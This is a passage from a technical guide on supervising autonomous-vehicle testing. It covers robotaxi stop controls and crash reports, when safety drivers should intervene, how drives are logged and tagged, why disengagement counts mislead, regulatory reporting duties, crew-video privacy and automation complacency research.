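| Who acts | Human delay | Braking | 30 mph | 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver alone | 1.5 s | 0.7 g | 33 m | 60 m |
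| Co-driver warns safety driver | 2.7 s | 0.7 g | 49 m | 84 m |
| Monitor presses button, hard stop | 1.3 s | 0.7 g | 31 m | 56 m |
| Monitor presses button, gentle stop | 1.3 s | 0.3 g | 48 m | 95 m |

If the button makes the car brake hard, it works as well as an attentive driver for anything that braking alone can solve. If the car brakes gently, the button is barely better than a spoken warning at 30 mph and worse at 45 mph. A developer should therefore measure both the braking force and the time it takes to press the button, and tell the crew the results.

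Most of the public evidence on such controls comes from Tesla's service in Austin, much of it from passengers' videos. Nobody outside the company seems to have been sure what the monitors' "kill switch" was. According to Torque News, observers assumed that Tesla had turned the Model Y's electronic door-open button into an emergency brake, because the monitors kept their fingers near it on each ride.

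The best-documented use of a stop control involved the central touchscreen, not that button. A robotaxi was pulling over to drop off a passenger when a UPS truck, with its reversing lights on, backed towards the same space. The car kept going until the monitor tapped "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen, and it stopped before hitting the truck, as Futurism reported from the passenger's video. The speed was low, and the monitor could see the truck reversing. With less time, a touchscreen would be a worse choice than a physical button, because the monitor has to look away from the road to find the right spot on the screen but can press a button already under a finger without looking.

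On another early trip, a monitor took over the driving in person, and Futurism could not establish why a remote operator, who could have done it, did not. A monitor in the passenger seat normally has to stop the car and move to the driver's seat to take over. Taking over this way can free a stuck car but can't prevent a collision.

Electrek (2025) argues that moving the supervisor out of the driver's seat was "purely for optics" and made the service less safe, because a person at the wheel has more ways to correct an error. The claim about motive is a guess, but the safety claim is hard to dispute, because a stop button can't steer round an obstacle, accelerate out of a junction or move the car off a railway crossing. Moving the supervisor could only be safer if a person at the wheel were more likely to cause crashes by taking over wrongly, and Tesla would need to show that with data.

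Tesla later moved monitors to the driver's seat in Austin as the service expanded onto highways, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. Monitors were still riding in the passenger seat in January 2026, so the change evidently did not cover every trip. Electrek suspected that regulation explained the timing. The move also has a practical reason, since stopping in a highway lane can be as dangerous as the hazard the monitor wanted to avoid.

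### The Austin crash reports

Tesla reported 17 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all in Austin and all with a safety monitor on board. It withheld the crash descriptions as confidential, then released them in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* and Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, both cover all 17. Tesla's descriptions do not mention anyone using a stop control or specify where the monitor was sitting. A monitor may have pressed a button too late in some of these crashes without Tesla recording it.

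In seven of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stationary or moving forward at 2 mph, which a stop control could not have prevented. In five others, the ADS drove at between 1 and 18 mph into something fixed or parked: a chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a kerb and a tow truck. A monitor had the best chance of stopping the car in these five, but the view from the passenger seat was probably poor in some of them. For example, the car struck the tow truck with its left mirror, which is on the far side from a monitor in the right-hand seat.

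The two crashes most informative about intervention happened after a monitor asked for help. In July 2025, a car had stopped at the side of the street and would not move, so the monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned left across the street, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

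At those speeds, a monitor with a finger on a working stop button could stop the car in about 6 m. It isn't clear that either monitor had a button that would override a remote operator. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places both monitors behind the wheel, where they would have had a brake pedal. If that is right, the failure was not in the stop control. The monitors may have assumed that the person they had asked for help could see the fence and the barricade.

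A third crash under remote control followed in Houston. Electrek (2026) notes that Tesla listed the driver there as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", the first time it had done so in 22 ADS crash reports. Three crashes can't establish how risky remote driving is without a count of the remote drives that went well, but they show that a crew's work doesn't end when it hands control to a remote driver. Whoever is in the car should watch a remote takeover at least as closely as they watch the ADS, and should know beforehand how to stop it.

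### Acting early or waiting

Crews have a reason to wait before taking over, because they test a prototype to find out what it does and every takeover cuts the test short. When the driver braked at the crossing, the log showed that at 40 m the ADS still had no plan to slow down, but it could not show whether the ADS would have braked at 35 m. A crew that takes over at every doubt will also send engineers many cases in which the software was about to do the right thing, and may never see how it behaves in difficult situations.

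One objection to waiting is that the pedestrian on the crossing has not agreed to take part. Waiting also uses up the time the safety driver would need if the software is wrong, and it relies on someone who has been sitting passively to react quickly and correctly at the last moment.

A lawsuit against Tesla contains the most explicit public account of a policy of delaying intervention. SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* reports that Javier Medrano, who managed test drives in Houston in 2024, alleges that Tesla trained operators to wait until the last possible moment to intervene so that it could gather data. He also says that he had to oversee 38 vehicles when the company's own limit was 15, and links this to collisions. Tesla dismissed Medrano, and he is suing for his job and back pay, so he has an interest in making the practice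 look bad. His claim concerns Full Self-Driving, which is driver assistance under SAE's definitions, but the person at the wheel faces the same dilemma about when to intervene.

AVSC, whose members include developers, has published the closest thing to a rule on the other side. It gives the test driver the "sole responsibility" of keeping the vehicle safe, so the driver may not compromise safety to collect data. Training should enable drivers to recognise the system's limits and take control "prior to a potentially unsafe condition". The guidance is voluntary. It gives no distance or time, and almost any busy street is "potentially unsafe", so two developers could follow it and still intervene at quite different moments. TuSimple's practice of stopping a test when somebody nearby drove badly was more concrete, though it covered only one kind of hazard.

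Simple arithmetic suggests that a company gains little by telling its drivers to wait until the last moment to intervene. At 45 mph, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice and react can still stop gently, at 0.3 g, if the hazard is at least 99 m away. Hard braking still works down to 60 m. The car covers the difference in about two seconds. At 30 mph the distances are 51 m and 33 m, and the difference is 1.3 seconds. Waiting until the last moment therefore adds at most two seconds of the software's behaviour and gives up the whole safety margin.

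Engineers can recover some of what those two seconds would have shown by running the recorded sensor data through the software again to see what it would have planned. This method becomes less reliable the further they go past the takeover, because the real car slowed down and the simulated one does not, and a pedestrian might have reacted differently to a car that kept coming. Deliberate tests of late behaviour belong on a closed course, where a dummy can stand in for the pedestrian. AVSC recommends training test drivers on closed courses, where they practise with faults and situations beyond the system's abilities, and says nobody should ever run fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

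The gentle-stop rule seems the best compromise for public roads. It lets the software show what it will do while mistakes still have minor consequences, and it gives the driver a definite point to stop waiting. At 45 mph, the co-driver has to notice the hazard 123 m away and start speaking at about 103 m to leave the driver room for a gentle stop. A fixed instruction to call out at 100 m, which was early enough at 36 km/h, would be slightly too late at 45 mph.

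The rule works only if the crew knows where the hazard is and how far away it is, and people are poor at judging 99 m from a moving car. On a familiar route, crews could agree on landmarks, or the console could draw a line across the planned path at the gentle-stop distance for the current speed. The rule also doesn't fit hazards from the side or behind, where braking may be the wrong response.

### When the intervention is the hazard

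A takeover can be a mistake. The driver may think the ADS is braking for nothing and press the accelerator, when it is braking for a cyclist the driver hasn't seen. Or the driver may brake hard for a shadow and surprise the car behind. Hard braking is as dangerous to a motorcyclist following the car when a person does it as when software does. In the Las Vegas crash, a Zoox test car braked too hard for a cyclist and a motorcycle ran into the back of it. Four days later, another motorcycle ran into the back of a second Zoox test car in San Francisco, according to the company's chronology for NHTSA.

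A driver who seems steady just after a takeover may also start to drift. In Large and colleagues' simulator trips, drivers held the middle of the lane for about three seconds after taking over, but some then drifted by as much as 1.5 m. Anything over 0.85 m put part of the car across the line. These were ordinary drivers on their first trip, and many had been using their phones. A trained safety driver should do better, but a co-driver would still be wise to watch the adjacent lanes for about ten seconds after a takeover before turning to the event tag.

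Two people acting at once can make a sound decision dangerous. If the car hesitates halfway across a junction with a lorry approaching from the side, the safety driver may accelerate to clear the junction just as the co-driver presses stop. Either action might have worked alone, but together they could leave the car in the lorry's path. The driver's pedals and steering therefore have to override the stop button whenever the driver is active, and the crew also needs a rule. Under Kalaiyarasan and colleagues' limit, the co-driver stops the car only if the safety driver is incapacitated. This prevents the conflict almost completely, but it also rules out the button when the driver is just looking the wrong way, and a spoken "disengage" is better for that case.

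Abrupt manoeuvres also injure the crew, even without a collision. In 2026, TechCrunch examined US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records on test drivers for Waymo and Zoox. According to SlashGear, the records showed at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of these injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes the injuries largely to aggressive braking. One Phoenix driver could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

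Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the software wrongly detected something on the road. In another case, a Waymo's steering wheel turned quickly and caught the driver's hand. This is a concern for any developer that, like Uber, tells its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel.

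Gizmodo reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies expanded into new cities and drove more test miles, and that some of the Waymo injuries happened at depots. Without knowing the hours worked or miles driven, nobody can tell from these figures whether the work became more dangerous or there was more of it.

The software caused most of these injuries, but a driver who intervenes by braking at the last moment puts the same forces on everyone in the car. The co-driver may be at greater risk than the driver, because they have no wheel to hold, get no warning before the brakes come on, and are often looking down at a laptop. If the driver takes over early enough to brake gently, neither is exposed to these forces.

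## Recording the drive and using the record

A takeover ends the software's attempt to handle a situation, so engineers can learn about that attempt afterwards only from the log. Test cars usually keep several records at once, and people tend to call all of them "the log" even though they differ in content, length and purpose.

| Record | What it contains | Time covered | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
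| Continuous log | Sensor data, software messages, vehicle signals and crew actions | The whole drive | Finding events nobody noticed and counting how often things happen |
| Triggered snapshot | The same data, or a selection | Usually tens of seconds around a trigger | Studying one event without storing the whole drive |
| Human tag | A time, a label and perhaps a note | One moment | Finding an event and learning why a person thought it mattered |
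| Crash recorder | A few vehicle signals, such as speed, braking and airbag deployment | Seconds around an impact | Reconstructing a crash, even if it destroys the main computer |

Of these, only the crash recorder is also found in ordinary cars. In American cars it has typically kept the last five seconds of data before an impact, and a federal rule of December 2024 lengthens that to 20 seconds for future models. Such a recorder could have shown how fast Uber's car was going in Tempe, but not that the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle.

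Besides the ADS's own cameras, Uber's car carried a separate fleet-monitoring device with cameras facing forwards, backwards and into the cabin, so the NTSB could compare the two sets of video. Uber also gave investigators a video reconstruction of the tablet, showing everything it had displayed and every touch. A developer with a two-person crew should keep the same record of its console, because engineers can't judge whether a co-driver missed a cue unless they know what was on the screen.

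### How much to keep

A prototype car with several lidars and a dozen cameras could plausibly produce 500 MB of raw sensor data a second. At that rate, a 60-second snapshot takes up 30 GB and an eight-hour shift takes up 14.4 TB. Over a wired connection of 1 gigabit per second, the snapshot takes four minutes to upload and the full shift takes 32 hours, four times as long as the drive.

If the crew tags 40 events in the shift, the snapshots take up 1.2 TB, a twelfth of the full log. Keeping only the snapshots saves storage but permanently loses the record of any event that nobody tagged and no trigger detected.

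A reasonable compromise is to keep raw sensor data only in snapshots and to log the software's results for the whole drive: detected objects, plans, mode, vehicle signals and tags. At 2 MB a second, this log takes up about 58 GB per shift. Engineers can then search the whole drive for events such as pedestrian markers that vanished near a crossing. They can't rerun the detection software on those moments unless a snapshot captured them, because that needs the raw data.

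### The seconds before the button

A snapshot has to include data from before the co-driver pressed the key, because the event is usually over by then. The recorder therefore writes continuously to a rolling buffer, a fixed-size block of memory in which new data replaces the oldest once the buffer is full. When the co-driver presses the key, the recorder copies the buffer to disk and adds the next few seconds. The standard recorder in ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, has a snapshot mode that works this way.

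Suppose the buffer holds 45 seconds and the recorder adds 15 seconds after the key press. At 500 MB a second, the buffer needs 22.5 GB of memory. Whether 45 seconds is long enough depends on how late the co-driver presses the key. At the crossing with the parked van, the woman's marker disappeared 11 seconds before the safety driver took over. If the co-driver sensibly watched the road for another 15 seconds before touching the console, the press came 26 seconds after the marker disappeared.

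A 45-second buffer starts 19 seconds before that moment and shows the woman approaching, but a 20-second buffer would start six seconds after it. Engineers would then see the car driving towards an apparently empty crossing, with no sign that the software had detected anyone. A short buffer therefore pressures the co-driver to press early, when the driver may need help watching the road.

If the co-driver triggers the recorder again while it is still saving a snapshot, it should extend that snapshot; otherwise the second event may be lost. A severe crash can cut the power before the copy is finished, which is one reason to have a separate crash recorder.

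### Clocks, versions and gaps

A log combines data from sensors and computers that each have their own clock. If the camera's clock is 100 ms ahead of the lidar's, their records of an object closing at 20 m/s will differ by 2 m, and an engineer may blame the software for an error that came from the recording. Developers commonly synchronise the clocks over the car's network with the Precision Time Protocol, which can keep them within microseconds of each other.

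People easily overlook the clock on the co-driver's laptop. If it is three seconds slow, every tag made at 20 m/s points to a place 60 m before the actual event. Sending the tag to the car's log as a message is safer, because it then gets its time stamp from the same clock as everything else in the log.

The log should also record when the software gave a command and when the car carried it out, which investigators could not establish for the planned slowdown in Tempe.

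Engineers also need to know which software, map, settings and sensor calibration the car was using. The NTSB could name the software version in the Uber car (2018.071.3p1) and the date of its last calibration, five days before the crash. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's new testing rules, companies must give the software version of each test vehicle when they apply for a permit. A prototype may get new software many times after that, so the log of each drive also has to include the version.

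Some messages never reach the log because the recorder or the network can't keep up. A 60-second snapshot should contain 600 scans from a lidar that scans ten times a second. If 12 consecutive scans are missing, the log has a gap of 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s covers 24 m. An object that seems to vanish during the gap may have been visible to the software the whole time. Storing the expected and recorded message counts with each snapshot would warn the engineer that messages are missing.

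ROS calls its log files "bags". ROS 1 had its own bag format. ROS 2 began with a small database format and now uses MCAP by default, an open format from Foxglove that can also hold data from other systems. An MCAP file normally contains the definitions of its message types, so engineers can read it years later without the original software. It also has an index, so a viewer can jump to a tag without reading through 14.4 TB. Each message carries the time a program published it and the time the recorder received it. A growing difference between the two is a sign that the recorder is falling behind.

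### Three tags and two icons

Uber's tablet is one of the few tagging systems used in a test programme that have been publicly described in detail. According to the NTSB, operators could tag three kinds of event: something of interest outside the car, such as a stopped school bus; an unusual action by the ADS, such as a wrong reaction to a situation it should have been able to handle; and a problem with equipment inside the car. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. Uber told operators to tag an event as soon as possible afterwards, if driving conditions made that safe.

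When an operator disengaged the ADS, two icons appeared on the tablet for 10 seconds. "Critical" was for takeovers in a potentially hazardous situation. "Autonomy" was for takeovers without a hazard, usually because the ADS had done something unusual. Uber wanted operators to press one of the icons if possible, then report the disengagement to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route.

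The limit of one or two touches made sense for an operator who was alone in the car and might be driving it. When Vasquez made her last tag on the night of the crash, she took control, tagged the disengagement and switched the ADS back on in about ten seconds. A co-driver can tag while someone else drives, so the labels can be more detailed.

Uber's labels omit most of what an engineer would want to know. An operator might press "Critical" because the planned path ran into a parked lorry, because a pedestrian ran out in front of a car that was already braking, or because a shadow looked like a pedestrian. All three get the same label, though only the first is clearly a software error. The two icons also mix up danger and cause. A planned path into a parked lorry is both a hazard and an autonomy problem, but the operator had to choose between them.

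The 10-second limit can also make the database understate the share of takeovers that were hazardous. A dangerous takeover keeps the operator busy for longer than a harmless one, so the icons are more likely to disappear before anyone presses them. Suppose 20 of 100 takeovers are hazardous, and operators label half of those but 90% of the rest. The database then contains 10 "Critical" and 72 "Autonomy" events, and the hazardous share seems to be 12%, not 20%. It would be better to leave the question on the screen until somebody answers it, and to count unanswered events separately.

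Voice notes recover much of the lost detail. The co-driver can say "no slowing for crossing, pedestrian lost behind van" in a few seconds without looking away from the road. If a cabin microphone records the crew's call-outs, the log already contains "Pedestrian lost behind van" from when it happened. That is better evidence than a note written at the next stop, when the co-driver knows how the event ended. But speech is harder to count and sort than labels, so somebody has to listen to the recording or check a transcript, and cabin noise will obscure some of the words.

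Automatic triggers can save a snapshot at every disengagement, hard braking or gap in the data, even if nobody notices the event. Developers can also set them to fire on known warning signs. A trigger for repeated label changes could have caught the system's changing classification of Herzberg in Tempe. A false trigger uses disk space and an engineer's time but doesn't distract the crew, so developers can set the threshold lower than for a console alert. It can't be too low, though, because 200 triggers in a shift would save 6 TB at 30 GB each.

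A trigger detects only the events that someone has defined in advance. If a car passes a cyclist a little too closely, with steady labels and a smooth plan, it may not set off any trigger, but a co-driver will notice. The two methods work best together, with the trigger recording the time and measurements and the co-driver adding the reason.

### From tag to fix

After the drive, an engineer first triages the event tagged at the crossing, deciding how urgent it is. Sorting events by what could plausibly have happened puts this one near the top, whereas sorting by outcome would put it near the bottom, because nobody was hurt and the car stopped with room to spare. The engineer also checks whether other crews have tagged the same fault, because ten reports of a vanished pedestrian may have one cause.

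In replay, a viewer plays the recorded messages back at their original pace. The NTSB built its second-by-second account of the Tempe crash partly from a playback that Uber supplied. If replay of the crossing shows that the software deleted the woman's track two seconds after the van hid her, then the planner was working from data that showed an empty crossing, and so it did not slow the car. In that case the fault is in the tracking, even though the co-driver noticed it in the plan.

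The engineer next runs the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software to see whether the error happens again. It may not, because messages can arrive in a slightly different order on an office computer. Until the engineer can reproduce the error reliably, a later run without it doesn't prove that it is fixed.

Replay cannot show what the ADS would have done if the driver had not braked. To estimate that, engineers run a counterfactual simulation, which starts from the recorded situation and leaves out the intervention. Because the driver braked at 2 m/s², the simulated car is 1 m ahead of the real one after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. The real sensors did not record the view from 9 m further on, where the lidar might have seen past the van. Engineers have to generate that view artificially, or skip detection and give the planner a list of objects.

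Other road users are a harder problem, because they react to what the car does. In the log, the woman steps out four seconds after the takeover, when the real car has slowed to about 7 km/h. The simulated car reaches the crossing just then, still doing 36 km/h. If the simulation repeats her recorded steps, the result is a collision or a very near miss, and a timing difference of a tenth of a second moves the car by a metre. But the log doesn't show whether she stepped out because the car was slowing, in which case she might have waited for one that kept coming, or stepped out without looking.

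An analyst can simulate the drive without the takeover many times, varying the pedestrian's behaviour. In one run she follows the recorded path, in another she stops at the kerb, and in others she sets off half a second earlier or later. If 6 of 20 runs end in a collision, the takeover was probably worthwhile. The chance of a collision can be estimated at 30% only if the runs reflect how often pedestrians behave in each way.

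Simulations are more convincing when the simulated car is more cautious than the real one. In Uber's rerun of the Tempe data, the later software braked early enough to stop well short of Herzberg, so it hardly matters that nobody knows how she would have reacted to a braking car. When engineers rerun a drive without the operator's intervention, the simulated car comes closer to people than the real one did, and the outcome depends on how those people would have reacted.

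For the crossing, the engineer can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking only whether the ADS had planned to slow down by the last point at which a gentle stop was possible. Almost all the data needed to answer this was logged before the takeover. If the ADS still planned at that point to cross at full speed, the software was wrong whether or not the woman would have stepped out.

A possible fix is to make the software keep a hidden pedestrian in memory for longer. The snapshot then becomes a regression test, a recorded case that every later version must pass. The fix must also pass the older cases, including ones where somebody walked behind a van and went away. If the software keeps people in memory for too long, the car will brake when nobody is there, and a driver behind may run into it. Engineers should also vary the new case, with a lorry in place of the van or the pedestrian on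 the other side, or the software may fit only that one recording.

Such checks can be narrow. After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression, along with its other changes, had not increased false alarms. But it was then testing at up to 25 mph and had resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about a road like Mill Avenue, where the car had been traveling at 45 mph. Waymo's school-bus failures appeared only after an update, which is a reason to keep situations the software previously handled correctly in the library too.

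### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, journalists and some companies ranked developers by miles per disengagement, using reports that California required from anyone testing there. The state has now dropped those reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the new rules took effect when they were approved on 28 April. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had lobbied for the change, but the department has a good case.

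The biggest flaw in counting disengagements is that the count depends on how early the crew takes over. For example, two crews might each drive 50,000 miles with the same software and meet 1,000 doubtful situations, 950 of which the software would handle correctly. A crew that takes over at every doubt records 1,000 disengagements, or one every 50 miles. A crew that waits until it is sure the software has failed records 50, or one every 1,000 miles. The second figure looks twenty times better, although the software is the same and the crew took far more risk. A public ranking based on this measure rewards the late interventions that a safety driver should avoid.

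The disengagement rate also depends on the roads. A lorry on an empty motorway will go further between disengagements than a taxi in a city centre, and a company that tests new software on its hardest streets will look worse than one that repeats an easy loop. Some disengagements are unrelated to driving. In Uber's cars, a problem with data recording could make the ADS disengage suddenly, so a faulty disk could have added to the count.

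Companies could also read the duty differently, since the department itself has described it in two ways. The old definition counted a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safety required the driver to take over. The department now describes the same duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

Disengagement counts were more useful inside one company, where the routes, crews and takeover policy could stay the same from one software version to the next, but even then a small count is weak evidence. California requires a company to complete at least 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver before it tests passenger cars without one. If the software had no failures in that distance, its failure rate could still be as high as one in about 16,700 miles at 95% confidence (by a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of miles).

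### What untagged events do to the figures

The log records every disengagement automatically, but it records software errors that did not lead to a takeover only if the co-driver tags them or a trigger fires. Suppose the software makes 100 errors, the driver takes over in 40, and the co-driver tags 15 of the other 60. The database then contains 55 errors, which makes the software look almost twice as reliable as it is. The errors also look more serious than they are, because 73% of the recorded errors led to a takeover, while the true share was 40%.

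A change in tagging can also look like a change in the software. If a tired or bored co-driver tags 6 errors instead of 15, the total falls from 55 to 46, and a manager may credit the latest update. A new co-driver who tags everything can make a good update look bad.

Developers can estimate how many errors they are missing. The most direct way is to have someone closely review random stretches of the continuous log and count the untagged errors. Another is to compare two independent sources, using the mark-recapture method that biologists use to estimate fish populations. If the co-driver tags 40 errors, automatic triggers catch 50 and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The lists contain 70 different errors, so about 30 errors are on neither list.

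The estimate is too low if the co-driver and the triggers tend to catch the same conspicuous errors, which is likely, but it is still better than assuming that 70 is the total. The console should not announce a trigger before the co-driver has had a chance to tag the event, because the two lists would then no longer be independent.

### What companies must report in the United States

The main federal duty is to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force from 16 June 2025 until April 2028, requires the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named to report certain crashes on public roads. It includes prototypes with a safety driver. The duty applies if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. An unsuccessful attempt to engage it during that time also counts.

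A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital, any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. It has until the 15th of the following month to report a less serious crash if the expected damage is above $1,000, or if the test car was the only vehicle involved or hit something. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

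If a safety driver takes over from the ADS 20 seconds before a crash, the crash still belongs in the ADS's record, so the log has to show the driving mode for at least the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that this window allows for the time a handover takes and for confusion about who is driving. A test car can also be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide. The co-driver should therefore tag what happens behind the car as well.

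The company's deadline runs from when it has information about a crash, from any source and in any form, including speech. If a co-driver mentions in a voice note that the mirror clipped a cyclist, the company probably has notice from that moment, even if nobody has listened to the recording. A developer that collects hours of voice notes therefore needs someone to hear the important ones within five days.

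The order does not cover near misses. NHTSA declined in May to add them or to collect mileage, and described the order as an early-warning system that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency would never receive a report of the event at the crossing. It would also miss many light rear-end collisions, because a company need not report one if another vehicle hit the test car, the expected damage is $1,000 or less and nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB, Uber cars in automated mode were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. A pattern of unnecessary braking would show up first in collisions like these.

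In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025), Consumer Reports objected to the new exemptions and said the order still did too little about underreporting. Outsiders also see less than NHTSA does, because companies may ask it to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the description of the crash. Tesla used this option for its Austin crashes until May 2026.

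California requires companies to report more than crashes. It has replaced disengagements with "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures", which the DMV defines as malfunctions in the ADS or another vehicle system that stop the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. With a safety driver on board, a company reports such a failure only if the driver took over in response to it. Companies must also supply data on hard braking and on driverless cars that get stuck, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the exact duties depend on the permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. The DMV expects the data monthly or quarterly.

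A company applying to test without a driver has to submit its record from the previous year: every system failure with a full description of the causes, every braking event that meets the state's definition, and copies of its federal collision reports. It also has to report each vehicle's autonomous mileage, so the state can calculate rates that NHTSA can't calculate from crash reports alone.

The new measure helps crews by removing the penalty for cautious takeovers, but the word "malfunction" is a weakness. In Tempe the ADS misread Herzberg without reporting any fault. If Vasquez had looked up and braked in time, a company could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned, so it had nothing to report. The definition also includes situations in which the driving performance is "degraded or inhibited", so the department could argue that such a failure must be reported. Until it does, the developer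 decides how to classify failures that its ADS doesn't report, and the co-driver's tag may be the only evidence that one occurred.

### UN and British provisions

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for production cars. It requires manufacturers to fit a "data storage system for automated driving", which records when the system switches on or off and how the driver overrides it, along with takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date and a time, accurate to about a second. The record is meant to establish whether the person or the system was driving. The regulation does not require images or lists of detected objects.

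The regulation applies to type approval, the process by which countries clear a model for sale, so it doesn't normally bind a prototype on trial. It is still a useful minimum for a test log, but it would be far too coarse as the only record, because the time from the emergency to the impact in Tempe was 1.2 seconds.

The British government's *Code of Practice: automated vehicle trialling*, written specifically for test vehicles, calls for a recorder that stores at least the mode, speed, steering and braking commands, lights and indicators, use of the horn, sensor data about nearby road users, and any remote commands that affect the car's movement. It should preferably record these at least ten times a second. Trial organisers should store the data securely, give it to the authorities on request, and be able to use it to show who or what was in control. The code is guidance, not law, but a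 court may consider a failure to follow it when deciding liability.

Neither text requires the co-driver's tags or a recording of the console. A developer could meet both and still be unable to show what the co-driver saw or said before a crash.

### Privacy of crew video

Cabin cameras and microphones record faces, private conversations and lapses of attention, often for a whole shift. Companies may use the same video to check that crews are watching the road, so crew members can't treat it as purely technical data. California's testing rules define personal information as data that can identify a vehicle's passengers, or an owner or lessee other than the manufacturer, which leaves out a co-driver who monitors the car. In Britain and the European Union, general data protection law covers the crew as well, so employers need a lawful reason to record them and must limit how long they keep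 the recordings.

Developers can reduce the intrusion by storing cabin video and sound in a separate file from the sensor data, with its own access list and an earlier deletion date. An engineer studying a lidar fault does not need to hear the crew's conversation. The deletion date should still leave time for someone to report a crash or a complaint, because the video can clear a crew member who was watching the road.

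## Complacency and the loss of vigilance

Cabin video can show that a crew member stopped watching the road, but it seldom shows why. A developer needs to know the reason, because a rest break may help someone who is tired but does little for someone who is wide awake and no longer expects the software to fail.

### Telling complacency from its neighbours

Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The NTSB bases this definition on a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. It also quotes an older NASA definition, which calls complacency "self-satisfaction" and ties it to an unjustified belief that the system is working. Only complacency in the first sense can be measured with a camera, because it concerns how often a person checks the system rather than how they feel.

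According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency involve a person monitoring an automated system, checking it less often than they should, and performing worse as a result.

Other problems can look like complacency to an observer. The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, whether or not they trust the system. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a system's output without looking for other evidence. It can lead someone to do nothing because no alert came, or to act on a wrong alert. Fatigue comes from too little sleep, long hours or monotony. Deliberate distraction is choosing to do something other than monitor the system.

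| Case | Likely explanation | What would change the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| After weeks of uneventful laps, a safety driver watches a show on a phone | Deliberate distraction, probably encouraged by complacency | The driver also does it when driving manually |
| A co-driver stares at the console for minutes without comparing it with the road | Complacency | A supervisor had asked for a fault to be traced during the drive |
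| A co-driver says "clear" because the screen shows an empty lane | Automation bias | The co-driver had also looked outside, but a van hid the pedestrian |
| A co-driver catches nearly every missing marker in the first half-hour and far fewer in the second hour | Vigilance decrement | The later markers were harder to spot |
| A driver who slept four hours reacts slowly from the start of the shift | Fatigue | The driver is just as slow after a full night's sleep |
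| A driver checks the mirror for one second and a dog runs out | None of these | The look lasted five seconds |

The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged visual distraction in the Tempe crash "a typical effect of automation complacency", treating complacency as a cause of the distraction rather than an alternative to it. That is plausible, but video of an automated drive can't confirm it without evidence of how she behaved when driving manually.

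A co-driver who stares at the console without paying attention is harder to detect than a driver using a phone, because looking at the console is part of the job and the co-driver appears diligent on video.

### A clock and a flight simulator

Buckley et al. (2016) credit the term "vigilance decrement" to Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who published his clock test in 1948. He was studying how long radar operators could keep watching for faint signals. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once. Participants had to press a key for each double jump. Over a two-hour watch, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline disappeared.

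Mackworth's clock involved no automation, so his participants had none to trust or distrust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the founding experiment on automation in 1993. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 worked on a simplified flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks. Software handled the third task, watching four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

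For half the participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in each of the first ten blocks, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) depending on the participant. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everybody completed 12 blocks in four sessions, and the software caught nothing in the last two blocks.

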